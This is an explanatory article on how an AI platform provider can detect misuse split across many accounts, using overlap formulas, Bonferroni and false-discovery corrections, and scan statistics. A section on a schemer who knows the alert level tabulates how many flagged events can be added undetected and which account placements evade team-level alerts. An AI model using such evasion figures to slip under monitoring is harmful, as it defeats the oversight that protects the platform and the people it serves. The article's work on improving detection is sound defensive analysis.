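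Splitting can also leave physical traces. FFIEC describes money orders, bought elsewhere in small amounts, that arrive at a bank with sequential serial numbers or the same handwriting on most of them. Each is unremarkable alone, but their resemblance is combination evidence, which exists only because someone divided the sum.

On an AI platform, a schemer who uses 20 accounts instead of one has to obtain and run them all, pass material between them and combine the results. The accounts may share payment details or working hours. The schemer also can't see which actions the classifier flags, so they can't reliably keep every account at exactly three flagged events. Random variation in the number of flags makes it more likely that at least one account will trigger an alert.

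Repeated work matters more, because each new account starts without the context of the others and may have to go over some of the same ground. Suppose this adds one flagged event per account. The scheme then produces 80 events instead of 60, or four per account. The account monitor's chance of an alert from any of the 20 accounts is still only about 2%, but the organisation monitor's power rises from 35% to about 73%.

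## Fitting the group to the scheme

Dilution and fragmentation both happen when the accounts a provider groups together differ from the accounts a scheme uses. One formula gives the loss in either case, and also in the common case where a group misses part of the scheme and includes uninvolved accounts.

### The overlap formula

Let A be the scheme's footprint and W the group the provider tests. |A| and |W| are the numbers of accounts in each, and |A∩W| is the number in both. Suppose every account averages λ benign events, independently of the others, and the scheme adds E events in total, E/|A| to each account in A.

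The group then contains |A∩W| · E/|A| scheme events, and its benign count has a standard deviation of √(λ|W|). Its signal strength is

S(W) = |A∩W| · E / (|A| · √(λ|W|))

If the provider happens to test exactly the right accounts, W = A and the strength is E/√(λ|A|). This is the best attainable strength, S*. Any other group gets a fraction of it:

S(W) = S* · |A∩W| / √(|A||W|)

The fraction, called the overlap, is 0 when the group and the footprint share no accounts and 1 when they are identical. *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand, 2010) uses the same fraction to define the distance between two groups of sensors.

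The overlap is easier to interpret when squared:

overlap² = (|A∩W| / |A|) · (|A∩W| / |W|)

The first factor is the share of the scheme's accounts that are in the group, and fragmentation lowers it. The second is the share of the group's accounts that belong to the scheme, and dilution lowers it.

In the running example, the organisation has five times as many accounts as the scheme, so its overlap is √(1/5), or 0.45. A group of four of the scheme's accounts is a fifth of the scheme's size, so it has the same overlap. The group's 12 extra events and standard deviation of 4 give a signal strength of 3.0, the same as the organisation's.

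Monitoring groups of four still has less power than monitoring organisations, because the platform has 2,500 groups of four but only 100 organisations. To keep false alarms to about one week in twenty, the provider must set the threshold for a group of four at 36 events, which is 5 standard deviations above its average of 16. A group with 12 scheme events reaches that threshold about 4% of the time. Even if the scheme's accounts exactly filled five such groups, the chance of at least one alert would be only about 17%, compared with 35% for the organisation.

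### The default levels and the true group

The table compares the three default levels with the scheme's own 20 accounts. The last row assumes that the provider tests those 20 as one of 50,000 groups of the same size, with a threshold of 127 events that keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm below 5%.

| Group tested | Accounts | Overlap | Signal strength | Threshold (standard deviations above average) | Power |
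| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 9% |
| Organisation | 100 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 35% |
| Account (any of the 20) | 1 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.55% |
| True group | 20 | 1 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 94% |

The 94% assumes that the scheme produces exactly 60 flagged events. If the number varies from week to week as a Poisson count with a mean of 60, power is about 87%. Either way, the records contain enough evidence to catch the scheme most of the time, but an alert at any one default level usually misses it. Running all three default alerts together would catch it about 40% of the time, with a false alarm in about one week in seven.

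A group that fits the scheme fairly well may not be good enough. Suppose the provider groups accounts by shared payment details, and one group contains 15 of the scheme's accounts and 10 uninvolved ones. The overlap is √(0.75 × 0.6) = 0.67, and the signal strength is 4.5, which is 1.5 times the organisation's. But if this group is also one of 50,000, its threshold is 5.2 standard deviations above average, and its power is only about 25%. The provider would do better with the organisation total, which has a lower threshold because the provider runs only 100 tests at that level.

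The provider also cannot find the true group by trying every possibility, because an organisation of 100 accounts contains about 5 × 10²⁰ different groups of 20.

### Time and kind of activity

A scheme also runs for a period of time and usually involves only some kinds of activity, so a monitor can be too broad or too narrow in either respect. Arias-Castro and colleagues deal with time by treating each sensor at each moment as a separate unit. A provider can likewise count account-days instead of accounts, or account-days for each kind of flag, and use the same formula.

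The calculation is simplest when the footprint and the tested group are both blocks. A block contains every combination of certain accounts, certain days and certain kinds of activity. Its size is the product of the three numbers, so the overlap is a product too:

overlap = (overlap in accounts) · (overlap in time) · (overlap in kind)

Sharpnack and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives*, derive this product for rectangles in any number of dimensions.

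Suppose the classifier sorts flags into eight equally common kinds, and all 60 scheme events fall into two of them. If the provider counted only those two kinds in the scheme's 20 accounts, it would expect 20 benign events a week instead of 80, and the signal strength would be 13.4. The organisation's weekly total covers five times as many accounts and four times as many kinds as the scheme does, so its overlap is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.22, which gives the same strength of 3.0 as before. If the provider added up four weeks at a time and the scheme lasted only one week, the overlap would halve again to 0.11, and the strength would fall to 1.5. Each of these three choices alone removes about half the signal, and together they remove almost 90% of it.

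The product rule fails when the footprint is not a block. Suppose each of the 20 accounts is used for the scheme on only one day, and these days are spread across the whole week. The scheme occupies 20 account-days, but the smallest block that contains it has 20 accounts and seven days, or 140 account-days. The overlap is √(20/140) = 0.38, even though the provider has the right accounts and the right week.

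### Covering many footprints with few windows

Small errors in window size reduce strength only a little. A window that contains the whole footprint keeps 71% of the best attainable strength if it is twice as large as the footprint, and 84% if it is 1.41 times as large. The provider therefore doesn't need to try every size. It can use a geometric ladder, in which each size is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the sizes double (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), every footprint is within a factor of √2, or about 1.41, of some size on the ladder, and 14 sizes are enough for footprints of 1 to 10,000 units.

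The ratio between sizes is a choice, and *Seeded Binary Segmentation* (2020), which describes a method for finding changes in a time series, leaves it to the user. With a ratio of √2 instead of 2, the signal would keep 92% of its strength at the worst error in size, rather than 84%, but the scheme would need about twice as many sizes.

The window also has to be in the right place. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) describes a set of windows for a series of observations, such as hourly counts. It groups the windows into size classes, with lengths doubling from one class to the next, and lets the windows in each class start and end only at points on a grid. The grid is coarser for longer windows, because moving one end of a long window by a single step hardly changes its contents.

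For a series of 10,000 observations, their rule includes every window shorter than 8 observations. Windows of 64 to 127 observations start and end at multiples of 19, and those of 1,024 to 2,047 at multiples of 400. The rule selects about 103,000 of the roughly 18 million possible windows in the same range of lengths. For any footprint in that range, at least one selected window keeps at least 78% of the best attainable strength.

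Walther and Perry found that this reduced set had about the same power as the full set, and sometimes slightly more. They suggest that running fewer tests lowers the thresholds enough to make up for the imperfect fit.

The saving is larger in two dimensions. Walther (2010), in *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics*, considers N points on a map and rectangles of every size and shape. The number of rectangles that contain different sets of points grows like N⁴, but a set that approximates them need only grow like N·(log N)². This is possible because of a second ladder, of shapes. Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains that one can start from a square and repeatedly multiply its width and divide its height by the same fixed number. This keeps the area the same and produces a long strip in a few steps.

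Sharpnack and Arias-Castro tested how fine such a set has to be. They added a faint rectangle to noisy images of 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 pixels and searched for it with sets of rectangles ranging from coarse to fine. Detection quickly approached its best level as the sets became finer, and they concluded that the remaining gains were generally not worth the extra computing time.

All these savings depend on order, because a window of 64 hours resembles the window that starts an hour later and one can stand in for the other. Accounts have no natural order, and two groups of 20 accounts may have nothing in common. The provider can still use a ladder of sizes, but needs another way to choose which accounts to group. *A Multiscale Scan Statistic for Adaptive Submatrix Localization* (2019) deals with a table whose rows and columns can be combined in any way. It scores each block with the same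 square-root scaling, but looks for the best block with a step-by-step search instead of a fixed list of windows.

### When the schemer knows the level

A schemer who knows how the provider adds up flags can choose the scheme's footprint, which has so far been left to chance. Suppose the schemer works inside one organisation, spreads the scheme's events evenly over some of its accounts, and accepts any weekly chance of an alert below 50%. The table shows the largest number of flagged events the scheme can add.

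| Accounts used | Account alert only | Organisation alert only | Both alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 45 | 67 | 45 |
| 20 | 140 | 67 | 67 |
| 100 | 500 | 67 | 67 |

If the provider uses only an account alert, the limit grows as the schemer adds accounts. An organisation alert alone keeps the limit at 67 however many accounts the schemer uses, but all 67 events can come from a single account that nobody examines. With both alerts, the limit is roughly the smaller of the two, or slightly less in practice because either alert can catch the scheme. Using both also produces about twice as many false alarms, unless the provider raises both thresholds.

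The limit of 67 applies to each organisation separately. A schemer with accounts in ten organisations could add about 37 events in each, or 370 in all, before the chance of an alert from any of them reached 50%. Here the platform total becomes useful, because it has an even chance of catching a scheme of about 330 events, wherever those events are. (With the correlation of 0.01 between accounts considered earlier, that figure would be about 3,300.)

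How much an extra level between account and organisation helps depends on where the boundaries run. Suppose each organisation consists of ten teams of ten accounts, and the provider also tests team totals. If the scheme's 20 accounts make up two complete teams, at least one team alert goes off about 87% of the time. If the schemer takes two accounts from each of the ten teams, the chance is below 1%. This is the zoning effect, with the schemer deliberately choosing the placement that is hardest to detect.

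Arias-Castro and colleagues judge a test by its worst-case risk, which is the probability of a false alarm plus the highest probability of a miss over all the footprints the scheme might have. A test with a risk of 1 is no better than guessing. For a scheme of 60 events in 20 accounts, the organisation alert does reasonably well if all 20 accounts must belong to one organisation. If the schemer can put one account in each of 20 organisations, the signal strength in each is only 0.15, and the worst-case risk is almost exactly 1. The result therefore depends heavily on which footprints the schemer can use. If opening an account in a second organisation requires a new contract and a new means of payment, some of the worst footprints may be impractical.

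### Where the formula fails

The formula treats all accounts as equally busy. Suppose 19 of the scheme's accounts average one benign event a week and the twentieth averages 100. The whole footprint then has a signal strength of 60/√119 = 5.5. Leaving out the busy account gives 57/√19 = 13.1, so the footprint is no longer the best group to test. If the scheme raises every account's count by the same percentage, the formula still works as long as size is measured in expected benign events instead of accounts. Walther's 2010 paper similarly measures a rectangle by the number of points inside it, not by its area.

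It also assumes the scheme divides its events evenly. If one account had 41 of the 60 events and the other 19 had one each, the full group would still have a strength of 6.7, but the busiest account alone would have 20.5. *Learning Patterns for Detection with Multiscale Scan Statistics* (2018) uses a more general version of the overlap for uneven signals. This version compares the shapes of the window and the signal instead of only counting what they share.

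With very small counts, signal strength is a poor guide to power. For an account with three scheme events, a bell-curve calculation puts the chance of reaching its threshold at about 0.0003%. The Poisson figure is 0.027%, about 80 times higher, because high counts are more common than a bell curve predicts when the average is only 4. For larger groups, the two calculations nearly agree, but correlation between accounts weakens detection more than the overlap suggests.

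The formula does not cover evidence that appears only when requests are combined. E is then zero, so the formula gives a best attainable strength of zero, even for exactly the right 20 accounts.

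## What it costs to test many groupings

Every extra test raises the alert threshold, which limits how many candidate groupings (sets of units that the monitor tests as possible footprints) a provider can usefully check. The threshold rises slowly with the number of tests, so the limit is high, but testing every possible group would far exceed it.

### Family-wise error and the Bonferroni correction

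If each of the 100 organisations had a 5% chance of a false alarm every week, the provider would get about five false alarms a week and would rarely have a week with none. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests, and the thresholds in the example keep it at or below 5% a week.

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the permitted error equally, so if the total is α and there are N tests, each test may give a false alarm with probability at most α/N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise rate is at most N · α/N = α. This holds even when the tests are related.

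The effect on the threshold is easiest to work out for counts that follow a bell curve. When t is large, the probability that such a count is at least t standard deviations above its average is approximately

P(Z ≥ t) ≈ e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

Setting this equal to α/N and taking logarithms gives

t²/2 + ln(t√(2π)) = ln N + ln(1/α)

As N grows, t²/2 and ln N become much larger than the other two terms, so t ≈ √(2 ln N). *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) states the exact result that the ratio of the Bonferroni threshold to √(2 ln N) tends to 1. This ratio is 1.08 for 100 tests and 1.01 for a million.

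| Groups tested | Number of tests | √(2 ln N) | Threshold at a 5% family-wise rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Every organisation | 100 | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| Every account | 10,000 | 4.29 | 4.42 |
| A list of plausible groups | 50,000 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| A longer list | 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Every set of 20 accounts within one organisation | 5 × 10²² | 10.2 | 10.2 |
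| Every set of 20 accounts on the platform | 4 × 10⁶¹ | 16.8 | 16.8 |

Going from 10,000 tests to a million adds only 0.9 standard deviations to the threshold, because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply. The exact Poisson thresholds in the example are higher (3.4 for an organisation, 5.3 for one of 50,000 groups of 20, and 6 for an account).

### Why a short list beats a fast computer

The scheme's own 20 accounts have a signal strength of 6.7, which is enough to detect them in a search of 50,000 plausible groups. The exact Poisson calculation shows that a search could cover about 60 million groups of 20 before the chance of catching the scheme drops to a half. But a search of every possible set of 20 accounts would miss the scheme, even if it tested only sets whose accounts all belong to the same organisation.

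More computing power would not help. In an ordinary week, the 20 busiest of the platform's 10,000 accounts together have about 233 flagged events by chance alone, while the scheme's 20 accounts together average 140. A computer that could check every set of 20 would find an enormous number of innocent sets with more flagged events than the scheme's.

The provider needs a reason to test some groups and ignore others, such as a shared payment card or accounts opened within the same hour. The list of groups to test has to contain the right group, or one close to it, so a longer list is sometimes better. Suppose the best match on a list of 50,000 groups is the one considered earlier, with 15 of the scheme's accounts and 10 uninvolved ones. The provider would catch the scheme about 25% of the time. If a list 100 times as long included the exact group, the chance would be 69%, even though testing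 more groups requires a higher threshold.

Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Mining of Massive Datasets*, give an example of a search that is too broad. The police want to find pairs of criminals who meet at hotels, so they look for any two people who were at the same hotel on two different days. There are a billion people, each of whom spends one day in 100 at one of 100,000 hotels, and the records cover 1,000 days. If everyone chooses hotels and days at random, about 250,000 innocent pairs will match. Ten real pairs would be hard to find among them. Requiring three shared days instead of two would reduce the expected number of innocent matches to about 0.08, but the police would miss any pair that met only twice.

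### Dividing the error among levels

Testing several levels at once multiplies the number of tests by a small number, so it should raise the detection thresholds only slightly. The provider can give the platform, organisation and account levels a third of the 5% each, then divide each third equally among the units at that level. The table gives bell-curve thresholds in standard deviations. It also shows how many flagged events a scheme inside a single unit would have to produce before the provider had at least an even chance of detecting it, using exact Poisson thresholds.

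| Level | Threshold with the full 5% | Threshold with a third of it | Events needed with the full 5% | Events needed with a third of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | 1.64 | 2.13 | 330 | 427 |
| Organisation | 3.29 | 3.59 | 68 | 75 |
| Account | 4.42 | 4.65 | 12 | 13 |

Dividing the allowed error rate among L levels raises a threshold of t by roughly ln(L)/t, so the increase is smaller when the threshold is already high. With 10,000 groups of each size, testing 14 sizes instead of one raises the threshold only from 4.42 to 4.96.

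The loss of power is easiest to see in the running example, because the scheme's 60 events are just short of what it takes to trigger the organisation alert. Testing all three levels lowers that alert's power from 35% to 23%, and the three levels together catch the scheme about 26% of the time. In return, the provider would always catch a scheme with 20 events in one account, which the organisation alert alone would catch only about 1% of the time.

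The provider needs a separate threshold for each level. If all 10,101 tests shared one threshold, the 10,000 account tests would almost entirely determine it, and organisations would have to reach 4.42 standard deviations instead of 3.59. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, measured this kind of loss in simulated series of 10,000 observations. In each series they raised the average over one stretch, keeping the signal's total strength at 4 standard deviations, and then tested stretches of every length. A single threshold caught 38% of the signals that covered 1% of the series and 39% of those that covered half of it. When they grouped the stretches by length and gave each group its own share of the permitted error, the figures rose to 41% and 86%. Long signals gained more because the many tests on short stretches no longer raised the threshold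 for long ones.

### Giving likely groups a larger share

The shares within a level don't have to be equal either. *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2006) studies a version of the Bonferroni correction in which test j has a weight w_j and is allowed a false-alarm probability of α·w_j/N. As long as the weights average 1, these probabilities still add up to α, so the family-wise guarantee is unchanged.

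Suppose that in 500 of the 50,000 candidate groups, the accounts share both a payment card and an unusual working pattern, and the provider allots half of the total permitted error to those 500 groups. If the group with 15 scheme accounts and 10 uninvolved ones is among them, its threshold falls from 152 events to 142, and the chance of catching it rises from 25% to 63%. If it is among the other 49,500, its threshold rises to 154 and the chance falls to 20%.

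Wasserman and Roeder found the same pattern in general when a few tests have large weights and the rest have weights just below 1: good guesses about which tests to favor raise power a lot, while bad guesses barely lower it. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) reports power gains of 50% or more over much of the range it considers, and three- to fourfold gains in the best cases. These figures assume ideal weights, which require the analyst to know which tests have a real effect.

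The provider has to choose the weights without looking at the counts it is about to test. It could set aside some of the data to choose them, but this is a poor substitute for outside knowledge. *Improving power in genome-wide association studies*, which applies weights to searches for disease genes, reports that weights estimated from part of the data did no better than an unweighted test on all of it, and that a strong advantage required prior information. On an AI platform, a schemer who learned which groups had large weights could avoid them, which is another reason to leave the remaining groups with nearly their full share.

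### When candidate groups overlap

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each test as if no two tests ever raised a false alarm at the same time. Two groups of 20 accounts that share 19 will nearly always raise false alarms in the same weeks, so testing the second group adds little to the chance of at least one false alarm. The correction still tightens the threshold as much as it would if the groups had no accounts in common.

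A series of n observations contains about n²/2 windows, or 50 million when n is 10,000. Treating each window as a separate test would put the threshold near √(2 ln 50,000,000) = 5.95, which is far too high. Chan and Walther show that the true threshold grows only as √(2 ln n), which is 4.29 here. Walther explains that only about n/w windows of length w fit side by side without overlapping, and the other windows of that length are strongly correlated with these.

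Groups that share no accounts can also be correlated, if something moves all their counts together. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) considers many tests with normally distributed statistics and the same correlation ρ between every pair. If there are no real effects, the Bonferroni family-wise rate is at most about α(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would keep it to about α/2 or less. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* shows that, for any positive ρ, the rate approaches zero as the number of tests grows. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that shared swings cause extra false alarms, because those alarms came from using too small a standard deviation, and these results assume the correct one.

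There are several ways to recover the lost power:

- The provider can test fewer groups. Walther and Perry found that a plain union bound (the sum of chances behind Bonferroni) worked well on their reduced set of windows, with weights that depend on length.
- It can simulate the largest score that benign activity would produce over all the groups and set the threshold from that, as scan statistics usually do.
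- It can set the threshold as if the tests were independent. *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing* (2026) uses a theorem that makes this safe for bell-curve tests with unknown correlations. The gain is tiny, since the provider would have 5.13% to divide instead of 5%.

None of this would let a search through every set of 20 accounts detect the scheme. The exact Bonferroni threshold for that search is about 273 events, and simulating the maximum would lower it only to about 240, far above the scheme's average of 140.

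### False discovery rate and fixed review budgets

A provider that sends alerts to human reviewers may not need to avoid every false alarm. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the share of alerts that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, where V is the number of false alerts and R is the total number of alerts. The ratio is set to 0 when there are no alerts.

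The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with a p-value for each test, the probability that benign activity alone would produce a result at least as extreme. The analyst sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than k·q/N, where q is the permitted false discovery rate. The first k tests raise alerts. The threshold for a single alert is q/N, the same as under Bonferroni, but for ten alerts it is ten times as high.

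Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons in one family. Three comparisons met the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The fourth-smallest p-value, for lower mortality in hospital, was 0.0095, which is above that limit but below the new procedure's limit for the fourth result, 4 × 0.0033 = 0.013. In one of their simulations of 32 tests, all with real effects, power rose from 42% to 65%.

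The gain depends on having several real effects. When there are none, every alert is false, so the false discovery rate is the same as the family-wise rate. A platform with one scheme, or none in most weeks, will benefit little.

With a fixed review budget, the provider skips the error calculation and sends reviewers as many of the most suspicious units as they have time for. The table compares the three rules for single accounts, using schemes that put 12 flagged events into one account and a review budget of 20 accounts a week.

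| | Family-wise rate of 5% | False discovery rate of 5% | Fixed budget of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rule promises | At least 19 in 20 scheme-free weeks have no alerts | The false share of alerts averages at most 5% | Reviewers never get more than 20 accounts |
| Average number of reviews in a scheme-free week | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Chance of reviewing the account, if there is one such scheme | 57% | 57% | over 99% |
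| Chance for each account, if there are ten | 57% | 76% | over 99% |

The budget finds more because it allows far more false alarms. In the running example, at least one of the scheme's 20 accounts would be among the week's 20 busiest about half the time, compared with 0.55% for the account alert. But the reviewer would see an account with 11 or 12 mildly suspicious events, only three of them from the scheme, alongside about 19 innocent accounts that looked much the same. The budget helps only if the reviewer can tell them apart by reading more closely. A place on the list also doesn't show how strong the evidence is, since the list has 20 accounts every week.

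False discovery control is harder to interpret when groups overlap. One scheme might trigger 50 overlapping groups, which would count as 50 correct alerts. A 5% limit on false discoveries would then allow two or three false alarms elsewhere. If the provider merged the 50 overlapping alerts into one case, most of its cases could be false. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also covers only independent tests.

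### Groups chosen after looking at the counts

All these corrections require the provider to know how many groups it is testing. An analyst who notices that 20 accounts in one organisation look busy, then tests those 20, has in effect searched every set of 20 accounts in the organisation. In an ordinary week, the 20 busiest of an organisation's 100 accounts have about 138 flagged events in total, almost as many as the scheme's accounts average. They would pass the threshold of 127 for a list of 50,000 groups in more than nine ordinary weeks out of ten.

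Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, traces warnings about it back to the 1940s and finds that it is still common. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it with 500 simulated cells, each with counts for five genes, all drawn from the same Poisson distribution. The researchers used a standard algorithm to split the cells into two clusters, then tested whether each gene's counts differed between the clusters. All five p-values were small, even though there were no real differences, because the algorithm had chosen the clusters to be as different as possible.

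The oldest remedy is to choose the groups with one part of the data and test them on another. Suppose the provider picks the 20 busiest accounts in each organisation one week and tests the resulting 100 groups on the next week's data. Innocent accounts that were busy by chance return to their usual average, so each innocent group has an expected count of 80, and a threshold of 112 keeps the family-wise rate below 5%. If the scheme uses the same accounts in both weeks, about 11 of them will be in the chosen group, and the provider will catch the scheme about 56% of the time.

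The drawback, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), is that each step uses only a fraction of the data. In the example, the provider could instead add up each organisation's events over both weeks and catch the scheme about 81% of the time. But splitting the data gives a more useful alert, since about 11 of the 20 accounts it lists belong to the scheme, compared with 20 of the organisation's 100 accounts.

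Testing on a second data set doesn't protect against false alarms if the analyst also uses that data to decide who belongs to which group. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that false alarms remained far too common even with separate data for defining the groups and testing them. Neufeld and colleagues explain that a rule learned from one set of cells still has to use the counts in the other set to sort those cells into groups. An analyst can avoid this problem by listing a group's accounts in one week and testing the same accounts in the next, but not by learning what a "busy" account looks like from half the accounts and then picking out the busy ones in the other half.

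A provider that can't wait another week can use Neufeld and colleagues' count splitting, which assigns each event at random to one of two sets. If the counts follow the Poisson model, the two sets are independent, so the provider can choose groups with one and test them on the other. An even split would reduce the strength of the scheme's true group from 6.7 to 4.7. According to *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026), the sets are no longer independent if the assumed distribution is wrong. On a real platform, for example, an account with a burst of benign events would tend to have high counts in both sets.

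Another approach, conditional selective inference, uses all the data and corrects the p-value for the way the analyst chose the group. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) describes the guarantee that, when there is no real difference between clusters, the test gives false alarms at no more than the stated rate among data sets that would have produced the same clusters. The correction has to fit the exact selection method, and Neufeld and colleagues knew of no way to compute it for their Poisson counts.

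It is usually easier to form the groups from records other than the flag counts, such as payment details or sign-up times. The provider can then list the groups before it looks at the counts and apply an ordinary correction for the number of groups. The provider still needs a suitable benign average for each group. For example, accounts that share a card may all belong to a security firm, whose counts will be high every week and in every split of the data.

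## Scan statistics: testing windows of every size

A provider that doesn't know how large a scheme is can test windows of many sizes and act only on the highest score, called the scan statistic. The provider compares this score with the highest scores that benign activity alone would produce over the same windows, which accounts for the number of tests.

Joseph Naus began the study of scan statistics in the 1960s with a window of fixed length that slides along a line. He asked how many randomly placed events the fullest window would contain. The analyst has to choose the window's length in advance. In 1997, Martin Kulldorff published a version for maps that also varies the window's size, using circles around each location up to a limit that the user sets. Health departments often use this version through a free program called SaTScan.

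### From a list of windows to an alert

The method has five steps:

1. The provider lists the windows it will test, such as circles on a map or the 50,000 candidate groups of 20 accounts in the running example.
2. For each window, it adds up the flagged events it observed, C, and the number it expected from ordinary use, B.
3. It turns C and B into a score.
4. It keeps the largest score and notes which window produced it.
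5. It simulates many weeks without a scheme, finds the largest score in each, and checks how often these beat the real one.

If R_beat of R simulated weeks have a higher maximum score than the real week, the p-value is (R_beat + 1)/(R + 1). For example, if nine of 999 simulated weeks have a higher maximum, the p-value is 0.01. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this step doesn't lose power when windows overlap.

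The score compares two explanations of the counts. *Semantic Scan* (2016), a paper on finding local events in streams of text, sets out the usual model. In ordinary use, each count follows a Poisson distribution around its expected value. If something is happening in the window, every expected value there is q times as high, for some q above 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is C ln q − (q − 1)B. The provider doesn't know q, so it uses the value that fits the data best, C/B. This gives the expectation-based Poisson score:

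F = C ln(C/B) + B − C

The score is zero if C is no larger than B. The table shows the score for the running example, with benign activity at its average. The last column gives the earlier alert thresholds as scores.

| Window | Expected (B) | Observed (C) | Score | Score needed for an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | 40,000 | 40,060 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Organisation | 400 | 460 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
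| One of the 20 accounts | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| True group | 80 | 140 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

A score of 18.3 means that the group's counts are about 93 million times as probable at 1.75 times the usual rate as at the usual rate itself. For the organisation, at its own best-fitting rate, the ratio is only 73. These ratios are valid as stated only for a window chosen before looking at the data. The highest score among 50,000 benign groups can reach 11.7, a ratio of about 120,000, in up to one week in twenty.

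### Comparing a window with its surroundings

Kulldorff's score compares the window with everything outside it, instead of only with its own expected count:

F_K = C_in ln(C_in/B_in) + C_out ln(C_out/B_out) − C_all ln(C_all/B_all)

This score is zero unless the ratio of observed to expected events is higher inside the window than outside. On the example platform, the scheme's 20 accounts are such a small share of the total that both scores are 18.3. The scores differ when a scheme uses a large share of the monitored accounts. Suppose a customer's security team scans only the customer's 100 accounts, and a scheme adds three events to each account it uses. The table gives both scores for the window that contains exactly the accounts the scheme uses.

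| Accounts in the scheme | Expectation-based score | Kulldorff's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18.3 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 45.9 | 20.7 |
| 80 | 73.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 91.7 | 0 |

Kulldorff's score stops rising when about half the accounts are in the scheme. It falls to zero when every account is in the scheme, because there are no normal accounts left to compare them with.

The same property helps when something harmless affects everyone. If a news story makes every account 5% busier, the expectation-based score for the platform total is about 49, far above the scheme's 18.3. Kulldorff's score for the total does not rise with this change because the ratio is the same everywhere, and the scheme's group would still score about 17.6 in such a week.

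*New Insight of Spatial Scan Statistics via Regression Model* (2025) shows that the two scores come from the same regression, except that Kulldorff's has an extra term for the overall rate. It also cites a proof that the scores are equivalent when the total expected count equals the total observed count and that total is very large. A provider that corrects for shared swings by rescaling its expected counts to match how busy the platform is that week therefore ends up with roughly Kulldorff's score, and can no longer notice a scheme that raises counts everywhere.

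The expectation-based score depends on a good forecast of B. *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data* (2017) recommends estimating B from data that predate the test period and that the analyst believes are free of outbreaks. The paper also adapts the score to counts with more zeros than a Poisson model predicts, which could suit accounts that have no flagged events in most weeks. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) lists versions for several other distributions, including the negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more than the Poisson model does.

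### Neill's comparison of twelve methods

In *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, Neill (2009) tested both scores, and a third that assumes counts follow a bell curve, on real health data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He combined each score with four ways of forecasting the expected counts, which gave twelve methods. All four forecasts used a 28-day average, with or without adjustments for the season and the day of the week.

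The four data sets were daily counts by ZIP code of emergency visits for respiratory complaints and of shop sales of thermometers, cough and cold remedies, and fever medicine. Neill added 1,000 simulated outbreaks of each of three sizes to each data set, 12,000 in all. Each outbreak lasted a week and grew steadily. Small outbreaks affected 1 to 10 ZIP codes, medium ones 10 to 20, and large ones the whole county (88 ZIP codes in the emergency data and 58 in the sales data). He set every method to give one false alarm a month on the original data.

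The table shows the share of outbreaks each score detected with both adjustments on, and the average number of days detection took. Neill counted a missed outbreak as seven days.

| Data set (average daily total) | Small outbreaks, expectation-based | Small outbreaks, Kulldorff | Large outbreaks, expectation-based | Large outbreaks, Kulldorff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency visits (34) | 88.5% (3.3 days) | 85.1% (3.6) | 100% (2.6) | 40.0% (5.7) |
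| Thermometers (41) | 94.7% (3.8) | 92.2% (4.1) | 93.2% (3.6) | 12.3% (6.5) |
| Cough and cold remedies (2,428) | 99.3% (2.6) | 99.5% (2.1) | 98.7% (3.1) | 60.8% (5.7) |
| Fever medicine (1,322) | 97.0% (3.9) | 99.4% (2.6) | 83.8% (4.7) | 23.9% (6.4) |

Kulldorff's score missed most large outbreaks in three of the four data sets and 39% of them in the fourth. The expectation-based score caught most of them, even though no search window covered more than a quarter of the grid that Neill laid over the county. During a county-wide outbreak, the counts in a window stand out against the forecast that the expectation-based score uses, but not much against the rest of the county, which Kulldorff's score uses for comparison.

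Kulldorff's score detected small outbreaks half a day sooner in one medicine series and 1.3 days sooner in the other. A likely reason is that medicine sales rose and fell together across the county. The variance of the county's daily total was about 2 times its mean for emergency visits and 8 times for thermometers, but 59 times for fever medicine and 351 times for cough and cold remedies. Neill had suggested beforehand that Kulldorff's score might work better when trends were badly estimated. He had also expected the bell-curve score to beat the expectation-based Poisson score on data with high and very variable counts, but overall it did worse.

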